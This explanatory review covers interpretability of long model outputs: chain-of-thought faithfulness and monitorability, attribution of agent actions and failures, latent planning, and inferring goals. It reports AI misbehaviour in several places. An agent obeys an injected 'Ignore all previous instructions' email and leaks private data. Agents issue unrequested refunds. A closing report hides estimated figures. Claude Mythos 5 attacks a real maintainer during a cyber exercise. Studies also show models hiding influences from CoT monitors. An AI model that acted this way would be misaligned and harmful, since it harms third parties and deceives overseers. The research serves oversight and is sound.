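Ye and colleagues' result for Gemma is more persuasive than the horizon. Gemma answered 99% of the logic questions correctly, yet damaging its reasoning had an average effect of −52.5%. The model evidently didn't need the written steps to favor the right answer.

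### When a task needs the reasoning

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of independence explains the known failures. As Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues recount the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), earlier experiments used tasks that the model could do without a trace, so the trace could be a justification for an answer the network had already computed. If a task is too hard to do without a trace, Emmons and colleagues argued, the model has to work through it in text, where a reader can follow. Bürger and colleagues report that in the few experiments known to meet this condition, readers could detect the relevant reasoning perfectly or almost perfectly.

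The work on nudged reasoning makes a related argument about harm. For a hidden motive to favor one sentence over another, the network has to recognize which sentence serves the motive within the computation for a single token, because writing out that reasoning would reveal the motive. This limits hidden influences to fairly simple ones, and a scheme with many dependent steps would probably have to appear in the text. The work concludes that leaving out things like the professor's hint does little to reduce the usefulness of reading traces, but accepts that small nudges over many decisions could have large effects.

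Bürger and colleagues tested whether necessary reasoning can still hide an influence. In their main example, an 8-billion-parameter model diagnosed thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. They deleted one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 traces with the fact and without it. If $p_1$ is the probability of the correct diagnosis with the fact and $p_0$ the probability without it, then the fact must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

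$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

For example, if the fact raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, $R$ is 20%. If the traces are faithful, at least 20% of those that reach the correct answer should then cite the fact as a reason. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, the researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. These factors almost never appeared as reasons in the traces. Because the answers were correct, the failure was only in the explanation.

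One possible explanation is that the model did the difficult reasoning in text and took the patient's sex into account only at the end. To check this, the researchers took traces that the model had written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt, and held the network's internal state for the trace fixed. They then forced an answer at the point where the model had settled on one. The patient's sex had only 7% of its usual effect, and the other detail had 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, as it did in the transplant experiment, so a trace can be necessary for the answer and still be influenced by such facts.

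This narrows the argument from necessity. A model may need to reason to reach a diagnosis without needing to reason about the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence becomes readable when the model has to use many consecutive tokens to reason about that influence, but they have yet to test this. Their tasks were harmless, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. They also assume that a faithful trace would mention a fact this influential.

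### What monitors detect in frontier models

A developer who wants to catch misconduct may not need a complete explanation. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measure monitorability, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can predict a specified property of the first model's behavior, such as whether the first model cheated on a test. They multiply the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

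Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that most frontier models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and more reinforcement learning didn't make models materially harder to monitor. At similar levels of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, though the smaller model used more computing power overall. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the resulting reasoning also helped in many tests.

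In separate tests, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their traces, even when told that someone is monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and more training.

These results are encouraging for oversight, but they don't establish faithfulness. A monitor checks for one property that its designers chose, while the reasoning may omit an influence that nobody thought to check for. The tests used GPT-5 as the monitor, so the results also predate the newest models.

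### Length, difficulty and training

The length of written reasoning by itself explains little about how faithful it is. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river lies south of a salt flat and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Models sometimes answered "no" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% to 13% and had practically no correlation with the length of the reasoning (0.009). *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found no simple relationship between a trace's length and how faithfully it expresses the model's confidence.

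On the same questions, longer reasoning can reveal more about what influenced the model. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared eight ways of changing how a 4-billion-parameter model reasons. The model mentioned misleading cues more often under methods that produced longer answers, with a correlation of 0.63. But longer reasoning also gives a small bias more chances to affect the answer. In the example of the two answers, if the model recalled 101 facts instead of 25, the same hint would make it pick B about 98% of the time.

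Difficulty is a better explanation for early commitment. Probes predicted answers least well on the task where reasoning helped most, and DeepSeek-R1's performative reasoning almost disappeared on hard science questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues predicted smaller models' answers less accurately at the start than the largest model's. The main evidence against this explanation is from Li and colleagues, whose two signals agreed less on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). That result depends heavily on one planning benchmark, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant.

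Difficulty doesn't explain omissions, since the thyroid model left out important influences even in cases it couldn't solve without reasoning. Uncertainty may matter more. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how far a model's answer depends on earlier steps that the written argument doesn't need. This hidden dependence was consistently greater when the model was less certain, but was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. A small nudge would also have the most effect when two answers are nearly equally likely.

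Training most likely explains what traces leave out. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models mainly to get right answers, which gives little incentive to report every influence. General reasoning training has mixed effects. Arcuschin and colleagues found that it reduced unacknowledged leaps of logic on hard mathematics problems in all three pairs of models they compared. Li and colleagues found that it changed the agreement between the two signals by −0.5, +5.6 and −10.6 percentage points, depending on model size.

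Training models to state what influenced them has had much larger effects. One such method, cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.

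## Explaining the runs of agents

Much of what an agent reads comes from web pages, error messages and search results, which depend on what it has just done. An explanation of its run therefore has to cover both the model and its environment.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight for "5/3", meaning 5 March. At step 4, the agent searches for 3 May. It then compares prices, picks a seat and fills in forms without another mistake, and at step 30 it pays for a ticket on the wrong day. Explaining step 30 by saying that the form was complete would be correct, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent misread the date at step 4. An ordinary program usually stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, and the effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later.

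### What changes when a model acts

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels of failure. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something wrong at one point, such as a command with a missing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, every command may be well formed, but the agent has decided to do the wrong thing. In one example, a user asks for a footballer's statistics from espn.com and the agent goes to Wikipedia instead.

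They argue that methods for finding mechanisms inside a network rely on three conditions that agents often break. The first is that the cause lies in a few parts of the network or a few words of the input, but an agent's decision may draw on the task, the web page and its earlier steps all at once. The second is that researchers can compare runs with nearly identical inputs, but after a single different action, two runs can be on different pages with different histories. The third is that everything that determines the outcome is inside the model, but the same computation may succeed one day and fail the next because a website has changed.

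The environment also makes resampling harder. A researcher can cut a reasoning trace at any sentence and continue it a hundred times, but restarting the flight booking at step 4 would also require restoring the prices and available seats. An email the agent has sent can't be taken back outside a simulation.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Aghzal and colleagues tested these ideas on an older model with 7 billion parameters, which carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received the task, a summary of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of allowed actions. It had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list. They counted an action as hallucinated if it was not on the list. Across 300 runs, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions were hallucinated.

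In one run, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a box labeled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box. It could have clicked "Shop" to open the inventory. When the researchers converted the network's intermediate activity directly into words, the later layers favored generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The model seems to have chosen a reasonable strategy without checking whether the page allowed it.

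To find the parts of the network responsible for the hallucinations, the researchers amplified each MLP's output tenfold, one at a time, and added noise to each attention head. Some of these changes caused hallucinations, but they were often of a different kind, such as the meaningless name "VAR-1000000000". Damaging a component can therefore make the model fail without showing how its usual failures arise.

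They then adjusted many components at once. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in one layer and halved the MLP outputs in three layers. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Valid actions are about twice as common as hallucinated ones, so at these rates the share of hallucinated actions would fall only from 32.6% to about 31.3%. No combination they tried controlled the failure, which suggests that its cause is spread widely, although an untested combination might work better.

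Adding noise to the prompt gave a clearer result. When the model had written "Search", the probability of that word was 0.67 with noise in the task description and 0.33 with noise in the action list. The list therefore influences the mistake, but the experiment doesn't show which property of the list matters, so it isn't clear what to change. In a simple question about the Eiffel Tower, by contrast, a researcher can replace the name with "Colosseum", and the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

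The researchers also tried to produce pairs of runs that differed in one respect. They removed a valid action from the list and ran the model again. Only 38% of these changes led to a hallucination. In the other cases, Aghzal and colleagues explain, the model chose another valid action. Some of the 38% may not involve invented elements, since repeating the removed action also counts as a hallucination. One step later, the model chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the text of the pages overlapped by about half. Researchers can therefore compare the two runs at the step where they split, but hardly at all after that.

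Probes were more successful. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written its thought or action, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it scored a random hallucinated action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time. Something in the context had already made the failure likely. But the probe may have only detected pages where people would expect a search box, so the result doesn't prove that the model had already decided on the action.

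The researchers tested whether the signal affected the output by pushing the network's activity in the direction that the probe associated with valid actions. Doing this just as the model began to name the page element fixed 85% of hallucinations and broke 7% of valid actions. Doing it at the end of the prompt fixed at most 42% of hallucinations, so the early signal seems to have less control over the action. A hallucination counted as fixed if the new action was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

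When the researchers presented the list as numbered text instead of JSON, a structured data format, the same steering fixed only 58% of hallucinations, and the probes predicted them much less well. The percentages are consistent with samples of just 41 and 31 hallucinations, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. What the probes found therefore depends partly on the format of the list. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text gave no clear explanation either, which is consistent with the wider problem of using sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar inputs.

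### Would more careful use of these tools be enough?

Some of these results support the view that existing tools would suffice if researchers used them more carefully. Steering fixed most of the failures in the original format, and a probe trained on several formats might be more robust. The 38% of altered prompts that did cause a hallucination differ from the originals by only one list entry, so researchers can compare each with its original to study that single step.

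Aghzal and colleagues argue that current tools give partial insights but not full explanations. When many components share the work, testing them one at a time misses their joint effect, and there are too many combinations to test. They acknowledge that they studied one model on one type of task with a subset of the available methods. Their evidence that the cause of hallucinated actions is spread across the network is stronger than their evidence that it is spread over time. They looked for the cause only within single steps and did not trace any hallucinated action to a decision several steps earlier.

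### Scoring the history behind an action

Other researchers leave the network's internals aside and ask which parts of the recorded history led to an action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, call this agentic attribution. They split a run into components, such as a user message, a thought, a stored memory or a tool's result. They then reveal the components to the model one by one and record how the probability of the final action $a$ changes. The score of component $c_i$ is

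$$g_i = \ln p(a \mid c_1,\dots,c_i) - \ln p(a \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

In one of their examples, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. Suppose the probability of the refund is 1% after the customer's question, 40% after the agent retrieves a memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings, and 80% after its next thought. The memory then scores 3.7 nats and the thought 0.7. A method that detects only errors might miss this case, because nothing in the run failed.

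Within a high-scoring component, the researchers score each sentence by adding two quantities. The first is how much the log-probability of the action falls when they remove the sentence. The second is the log-probability given the sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the full history. The full history appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels out:

$$\text{score}(s) = \ln p(a \mid s \text{ alone}) - \ln p(a \mid \text{everything except } s).$$

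A sentence ranks highly if it makes the action likely by itself and the rest of the history, without that sentence, does not. In one example, an agent opened an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions" and sent private details to a stranger. The injected instruction ranked highest.

The component scores depend on order. If two memories both recommend refunds, the one given to the model first gets most of the credit. Removing one memory at a time can instead make each seem unimportant, because the other is still present. The agent's own last thought can also take some of the credit, as intermediate text does in other long outputs.

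Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they had designed themselves. In 94% of cases, the sentence it ranked highest was one that all five annotators had marked as influential, compared with 81% for simply removing sentences. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference is small. The annotators marked what they thought had driven the agent, so agreement with them measures plausibility. The better evidence of faithfulness is that the method computes its scores by changing the input to the same model that had acted.

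### Finding the first decisive error

Failure attribution has a narrower aim, which is to find the step responsible for a failed run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the final symptom, where the failure becomes visible, from the decisive step. Let $Z$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that would follow from a corrected step $i$. The decisive step of a failed run is the earliest one whose correction would rescue it:

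$$i^* = \min\{\,i : Z(\tau^{(i)}) = 0\,\}.$$

In the flight example, the payment at step 30 is the symptom and the search at step 4 is decisive.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a correction usually changes the probability of success instead of guaranteeing it. Applying the definition strictly would mean running the agent many times from the corrected step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes a similar position in its title. For Who&When, the benchmark that introduced this task in 2025, experts instead labeled the failures in existing logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

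A larger successor, Who&When Pro, sets its labels by experiment. According to *ReCast* (2026), the creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. This is a better standard, although inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own. Harmless changes can also pass the test by chance. If an agent succeeds in 80% of reruns from some point, a change with no effect would still be followed by a failure 20% of the time.

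People don't always agree on the decisive step either. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators' agreement was 0.91 on runs by customer-service agents but 0.67 on longer coding runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

One way to find the decisive step is to follow the dependencies between steps. The payment depended on the form, the form on the chosen flight, and the flight on the date in the search. *FALAT* (2026) automates this in four stages. It builds a set of candidate steps from expectations about the task, prunes the set using the dependencies, searches along them while verifying candidates, and searches again locally.

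Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, identify a reason that simpler methods often pick a step that is too late. After a wrong click, an agent may spend many steps on error messages and failed retries, which look worse than the click itself. They call this downstream contamination. Their method, SOAP, first gives each step a score $S$ for how unusual the activity it produces in a language model is, compared with steps from other failed runs. It then adds evidence from later steps:

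$$\tilde{S}(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the average score of the steps after $s_i$, weighted by how much attention each pays to $s_i$, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong click scores 0.5, the later steps that draw on it average 0.9, and $\gamma$ is 0.6. The click's total is 1.04. A final step that scores 0.9 stays at 0.9, because nothing comes after it.

The table shows how often three methods named the decisive step. TraceElephant and CORRECT-Error are two other collections of failed runs.

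| Failed runs | Average steps | GPT-4o, reading the whole log once | ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | SOAP with an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built agents | 9 | 15% | 39% | 46% |
| CORRECT-Error | 10 | 28% | 60% | 65% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 21 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 29 | 6% | 28% | 30% |
| Who&When, hand-built agents | 52 | 7% | 22% | 29% |

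With a different small model, SOAP reached 48% and 34% on the two parts of Who&When. Accuracy is generally lower on longer runs, although the collections also differ in other ways. The samples are also small, with only 29 test runs in the last row. SOAP still scored higher than methods that used GPT-5 as the judge, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues didn't report results for the strongest models of late 2026, which may read logs much better.

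The second step of SOAP raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the automatically built agents, where simply favoring earlier steps reached 41%. On CORRECT-Error, the second step added less than half a point.

### Causes far from their effects

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured how distance affects attribution. Their benchmark has 1,351 runs that end in a completed task, an unsafe action or a refusal. For each run, a language model labeled the one component most responsible for the outcome. The labels then went through automatic checks, a second review by a language model and human review, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

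Leave-one-out, a simple method that removes one component at a time, did best overall, ranking the labeled cause first in 54% of runs. The step-by-step scores of Qian and colleagues, another simple method, ranked it first in 37%. The labeled cause comes immediately before the action in 38% of the runs, so always choosing the preceding component would have done slightly better than the step-by-step scores.

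Both methods became less accurate when other components separated the cause from the action:

| Outcome | Leave-one-out, cause just before | Leave-one-out, cause further back | Step-by-step, cause just before | Step-by-step, cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 85% | 37% | 41% | 30% |
| Refusal | 95% | 45% | 18% | 13% |
| Completed task | 100% | 12% | 100% | 47% |

The perfect scores mean little because those runs had only two components to choose from. For completed tasks, the labeled cause is usually the user's original request. Leave-one-out probably misses it because later steps repeat what the user asked for, so the action stays likely even when the request is removed. The step-by-step scores measure the request's effect when it first appears, before later steps repeat it.

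The distances in this benchmark are still short. Runs average 7 to 22 components, depending on the source, and the labeled cause is on average two to four components before the action. Accuracy falls even within these short runs, which is a bad sign for runs of several hundred steps, but these results don't show how large the fall would be.

### Asking about one part of an action

An action can have several causes because it contains several decisions. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. A company policy may explain why it canceled, while the customer's first message explains which reservation number it used. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the attribution method a question as well as the run. Its benchmark has 1,396 questions about policies, the sources of particular details, unsafe behavior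 and the spread of failures. GPT-5.6 proposed the answers and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the cases they both examined.

Their method compares the action with an alternative that lacks the part in question. To find the source of the reservation number, it contrasts the cancellation with one that doesn't commit to that number. It measures how sensitive a small model's preference between the two is to each token of the history. If $a_i$ is this sensitivity and $R_i$ is the token's similarity to the question, the token's weight is

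$$w_i = a_i\, e^{R_i/\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ gives the question more influence. At a $\tau$ of 0.1, a token with a similarity of 0.3 gets about seven times the weight of an equally sensitive token with a similarity of 0.1. Three small models rank the history in this way, and another language model chooses among their top candidates when they disagree.

This system found the right source for 64.5% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that simply read the run, found it for 60.4%, though it is no longer among the strongest models available. In a separate test on the same actions, the rankings became worse when the researchers made the question vaguer, and worse still when they asked about a different part of the action. So the method responds to the question, and the contrast avoids crediting parts of the history that matter only for other details.

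Liu and colleagues define the benchmark's answer as the basis for an action in the visible history, which they separate from the causes inside the acting model. The small models that stand in for the acting model never see its internals, yet in a comparison on runs by open models, some of them ranked sources better than the acting model did. This suggests that the benchmark tests how well a method finds connections in the text. An auditor can use those connections to check whether a policy supported a cancellation, but they don't establish that the agent canceled because of the policy.

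### Feature scores and trace-based diagnosis

Chaduvula and colleagues compared two approaches to explanation. The first uses SHAP and LIME, standard methods that score the features behind a single prediction. On a simple classifier of job advertisements, the feature rankings stayed similar when the input changed slightly, with a correlation of 0.86. In the second approach, which they used for agents, GPT-5 read the log of each run without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six requirements the agent had violated.

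On 50 airline tasks, the problem most clearly associated with failure was inconsistent state tracking, where an agent loses track of facts such as which flight it has changed. GPT-5 found this problem in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 73.5% of runs without it and 37.5% of runs with it.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions. The percentages fit 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. Because the paper tested six requirements, one gap this large could be partly luck. Violations of another requirement, correct use of tools, were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents that attempt more with their tools also make more small, recoverable mistakes.

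Chaduvula and colleagues also used SHAP on the agent runs, but only to explain a simple model that predicted success from the six yes-or-no marks. SHAP ranked the requirements sensibly on average, but it couldn't show where a particular run went wrong because the marks contain no information about individual steps. This isn't a fair test of attribution, since methods like leave-one-out work on the steps themselves. The log reader can identify a step and the requirement it violated, but the researchers didn't correct any of those steps and rerun the agent, so its diagnoses are still hypotheses about the cause.

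### The agent's closing report

Most users never read the log of a long run. They read the message the agent writes at the end, which describes what it did and found. This report is also an explanation of the run, and it covers hundreds of steps in a few sentences. Reasoning written during a run can influence later actions, but the report is written after all of them, so it can't have influenced the run, whether or not it describes it accurately.

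Suppose an agent has to update a sales summary from three files, and one file is missing. The agent estimates the missing figures and reports, "I updated the summary with the latest sales." A wrong estimate would be an error in the work, but the report is unfaithful even if the estimate is right, because it leaves out that some figures are estimates. If the agent had stopped and reported the missing file, the task would be unfinished but the report would be faithful.

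A developer could try to prevent such omissions by instructing the agent to report every obstacle it met. If omissions then became rarer, the agent must already have been able to report at least some of those obstacles. The reports could still be incomplete, because the agent may leave out things it didn't treat as obstacles, such as a guess it made.

Closing reports are easier to check than most explanations, because the log records every command and its result. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend comparing what an agent states with what it did and showing any discrepancies. A program could list the commands that failed and look for each one in the report. But a useful report should include the obstacles that affected the result, not every mistyped command that the agent corrected a moment later, and the log may not show which obstacles affected the result. A researcher could test this for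 the missing sales file by restoring it, running the agent again several times and seeing whether the summary changes.

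## What long generations can show about plans and goals

An agent that works for 300 steps to make a program pass its tests appears to have a plan and a goal. These words cover at least three different claims about a model, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents a future word now | "Rabbit" is active before the model starts a line that ends in "rabbit" | Changing the representation changes the later word |
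| The model has a plan that shapes many later steps | The model decides to rewrite part of a program and spends 200 steps on it | Changing the plan changes the steps in between to suit the new plan |
| The model pursues a goal across situations | The model tries to make tests pass in any program, despite obstacles | Rival goals predict different behavior in new situations, and the model's behavior fits only one of them |

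A model can choose a rhyme in advance without having planned how the poem will end. It can also follow a long plan that a user wrote in the prompt, but this reveals little about what goals it would pursue elsewhere.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence that a language model represents a future word comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This is evidence that the model didn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

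The researchers then changed the model's activity at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word about 70% of the time.

The intervention is important because a probe can often predict a future word that the model hasn't planned. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, but writing them takes no planning. They therefore say a model is planning only if a representation of a later word causes it to write that word (forward planning) and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

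They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin." A representation of "Austin" might be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" two words later. This would be only forward planning, because the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital. The poem meets both conditions, because the injected word changed the rest of the line as well as its ending.

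### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally ends with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", a model has to take into account the word that will follow. All five models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a", the more common word. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "an".

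Smaller models could sometimes determine the later word but did not choose earlier words to fit it. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", some could calculate that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, such as "accountant", the models became worse at writing "an" but hardly worse at writing "a", their default. Amplifying the features fivefold in examples the models had got wrong greatly improved performance on "an". This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

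Planning a whole line was much rarer. Given the first lines of 985 couplets, the largest model completed about 60% with a full rhyme. It usually started the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, it attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound to rhyme with.

They suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and injected those for another. The largest model then ended its line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each line written under steering and checked whether the rest of the line suited the new rhyme. When steered toward that rhyme, the model was no more likely to produce it after the new line than after the original one. The steering had changed the wording of the line, but apparently not in a way that prepared for the new ending.

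Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have chosen a particular word, while the Qwen3 models mostly represented a sound. Many words share a sound, so a line needs less preparation to reach a sound than to reach a particular word. In a few couplets, the larger Qwen3 models had features for a specific word. When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features during simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night". The result depended heavily on how strongly the features were activated. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the largest model they studied.

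*Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared three families of models using probes and interventions at the line break. In all three, probes found more information compatible with planning as the models got larger. But only models of a particular scale and architecture formed places where this information affected the output, so size isn't the only factor. A study that used only probes would have overestimated how many of these models plan.

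*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network, which can choose a strong move in a single pass, without a separate search program. In difficult puzzles with one clearly best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the network's activity at the square where that later move would end also had an unusually large effect on its choice of the current move. The network therefore uses information about a future move. But it computes its choice again from the new position each turn, so it may find the same line of play again without having kept a plan.

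### From one line to a thousand tokens

The second line of a couplet has about ten tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens is about as long as 100 such lines. If a model wrote a 100-line poem and chose each line's rhyme at the preceding line break, every line would pass Anthropic's test, even though no plan extended more than about ten tokens ahead. The poem could still be coherent, because the model reads all the earlier lines before it writes the next one.

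A late effect of an early intervention doesn't prove a long plan either. In the story about Maria, changing "late" to "early" can change everything that follows, even if the model chooses each word without looking ahead. A better test would change the plan while keeping the text the same. Suppose a model is writing a mystery in which the gardener is guilty. A researcher could give two runs the same neutral opening, steer the network toward the cook while it reads the opening in one run, then stop steering and let both runs continue. If clues against the cook begin to appear in the steered run, the internal activity must have caused the difference, because the two openings are identical.

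Even this result would show only that the steering affected the first clues. Once a clue against the cook is in the text, the model can build on it without any hidden plan. To find out whether the plan lasts, the researcher could replace the early clues with neutral text, keep the steered activity from the opening, and check whether new clues still point to the cook. No published result on rhymes includes a test like this.

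A plan is easier to study when the model writes it down. Using resampling, Bogdan and colleagues found that planning sentences had a large influence on reasoning models' final answers. A written plan can guide hundreds of later steps because the model can reread it, so the network itself may only need to work out the next step.

Current models may also plan further ahead than these experiments show. The largest model Hanna and Ameisen intervened on had 14 billion parameters, and they cite Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that training on fixed text can discourage planning. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own poor choices, which may encourage planning. Most frontier models now get a lot of reinforcement learning, so the lack of long plans in Qwen3 is weak evidence that they don't make long plans either.

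The available tools are also limited because the graphs in this study, like local replacement models, explain one token at a time, but a hidden goal might never produce a single decisive token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing causes back from a pattern of internal activity that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request, but few researchers have tried this.

### When weak evidence adds up

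Length makes it harder for a copy to match a model, but it can make it easier to identify a goal. Suppose two hypotheses about an agent's goal, $G_1$ and $G_2$, each assign a probability to every step. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after $N$ steps are

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_N)}{P(G_2 \mid x_1,\dots,x_N)} = \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)} \prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, G_1)}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, G_2)}.$$

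If every step is 1.05 times as likely under $G_1$ as under $G_2$, a single step provides almost no evidence for $G_1$, but 100 independent steps multiply its odds by $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. Even odds would become about 131 to 1. If the odds of $G_1$ began at 1 to 1,000, they would rise to about 1 to 8, and $G_1$ would still be less likely than $G_2$.

The same arithmetic helps researchers detect hidden influences. In the earlier example, a hint raised the chance that each recalled fact supported answer B from 50% to 60%, which a reader could hardly detect in one trace of 25 facts. But small differences add up, as in the chain rule. Ten separate traces with the hint contain 250 facts, which together provide about 5 nats of evidence, or odds of about 150 to 1.

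The steps of one run are rarely independent. Suppose an agent decides at step 5 to edit a test file and spends the next 20 steps doing so. The decision may be evidence about the agent's goal, but any agent that made it would take much the same 20 steps. Once the decision is made, these steps are about equally likely under both hypotheses, so each has a ratio close to 1. A researcher who assigns a ratio of 1.05 to the decision and to each of the 20 steps counts the decision 21 times. The table shows how the odds fall if only some of the 100 steps are separate choices and the rest follow from them.

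| Separate choices among 100 steps | Odds, starting from 1 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 131 to 1 |
| 50 | 11 to 1 |
| 20 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

Errors in the assumed ratio also multiply. If the researcher overlooks an ordinary reason for the agent's choices, the true ratio might be 0.99 instead of 1.05. After one hundred independent steps, the researcher would report evidence of 131 to 1 in favor of $G_1$, when the correct figure is 0.37 to 1, slightly against it. This is a serious risk because nobody can calculate exactly what an agent with a given goal would do next.

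More steps can't help when two hypotheses predict the same behavior. Suppose one hypothesis is that the goal of a travel agent's software is to serve its users, and the other is that its goal is to get high ratings. If users always give high ratings for good service, the likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses stays at 1 however many steps there are. To distinguish them, the researcher has to find or create a situation where good service and high ratings require different behavior.

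### Replaying an incident with new information

A security incident in July 2026 let researchers vary the situation of a real agent. During a cybersecurity exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had no connection to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off.

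During the attack, the model called the people it targeted "personas". A natural explanation is that it thought they were fictional characters in the exercise. If so, it should have stopped once it had good evidence that they were real. At AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

Long agent runs exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the model periodically writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model continued from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of added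 information. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules of the exercise allowed it.

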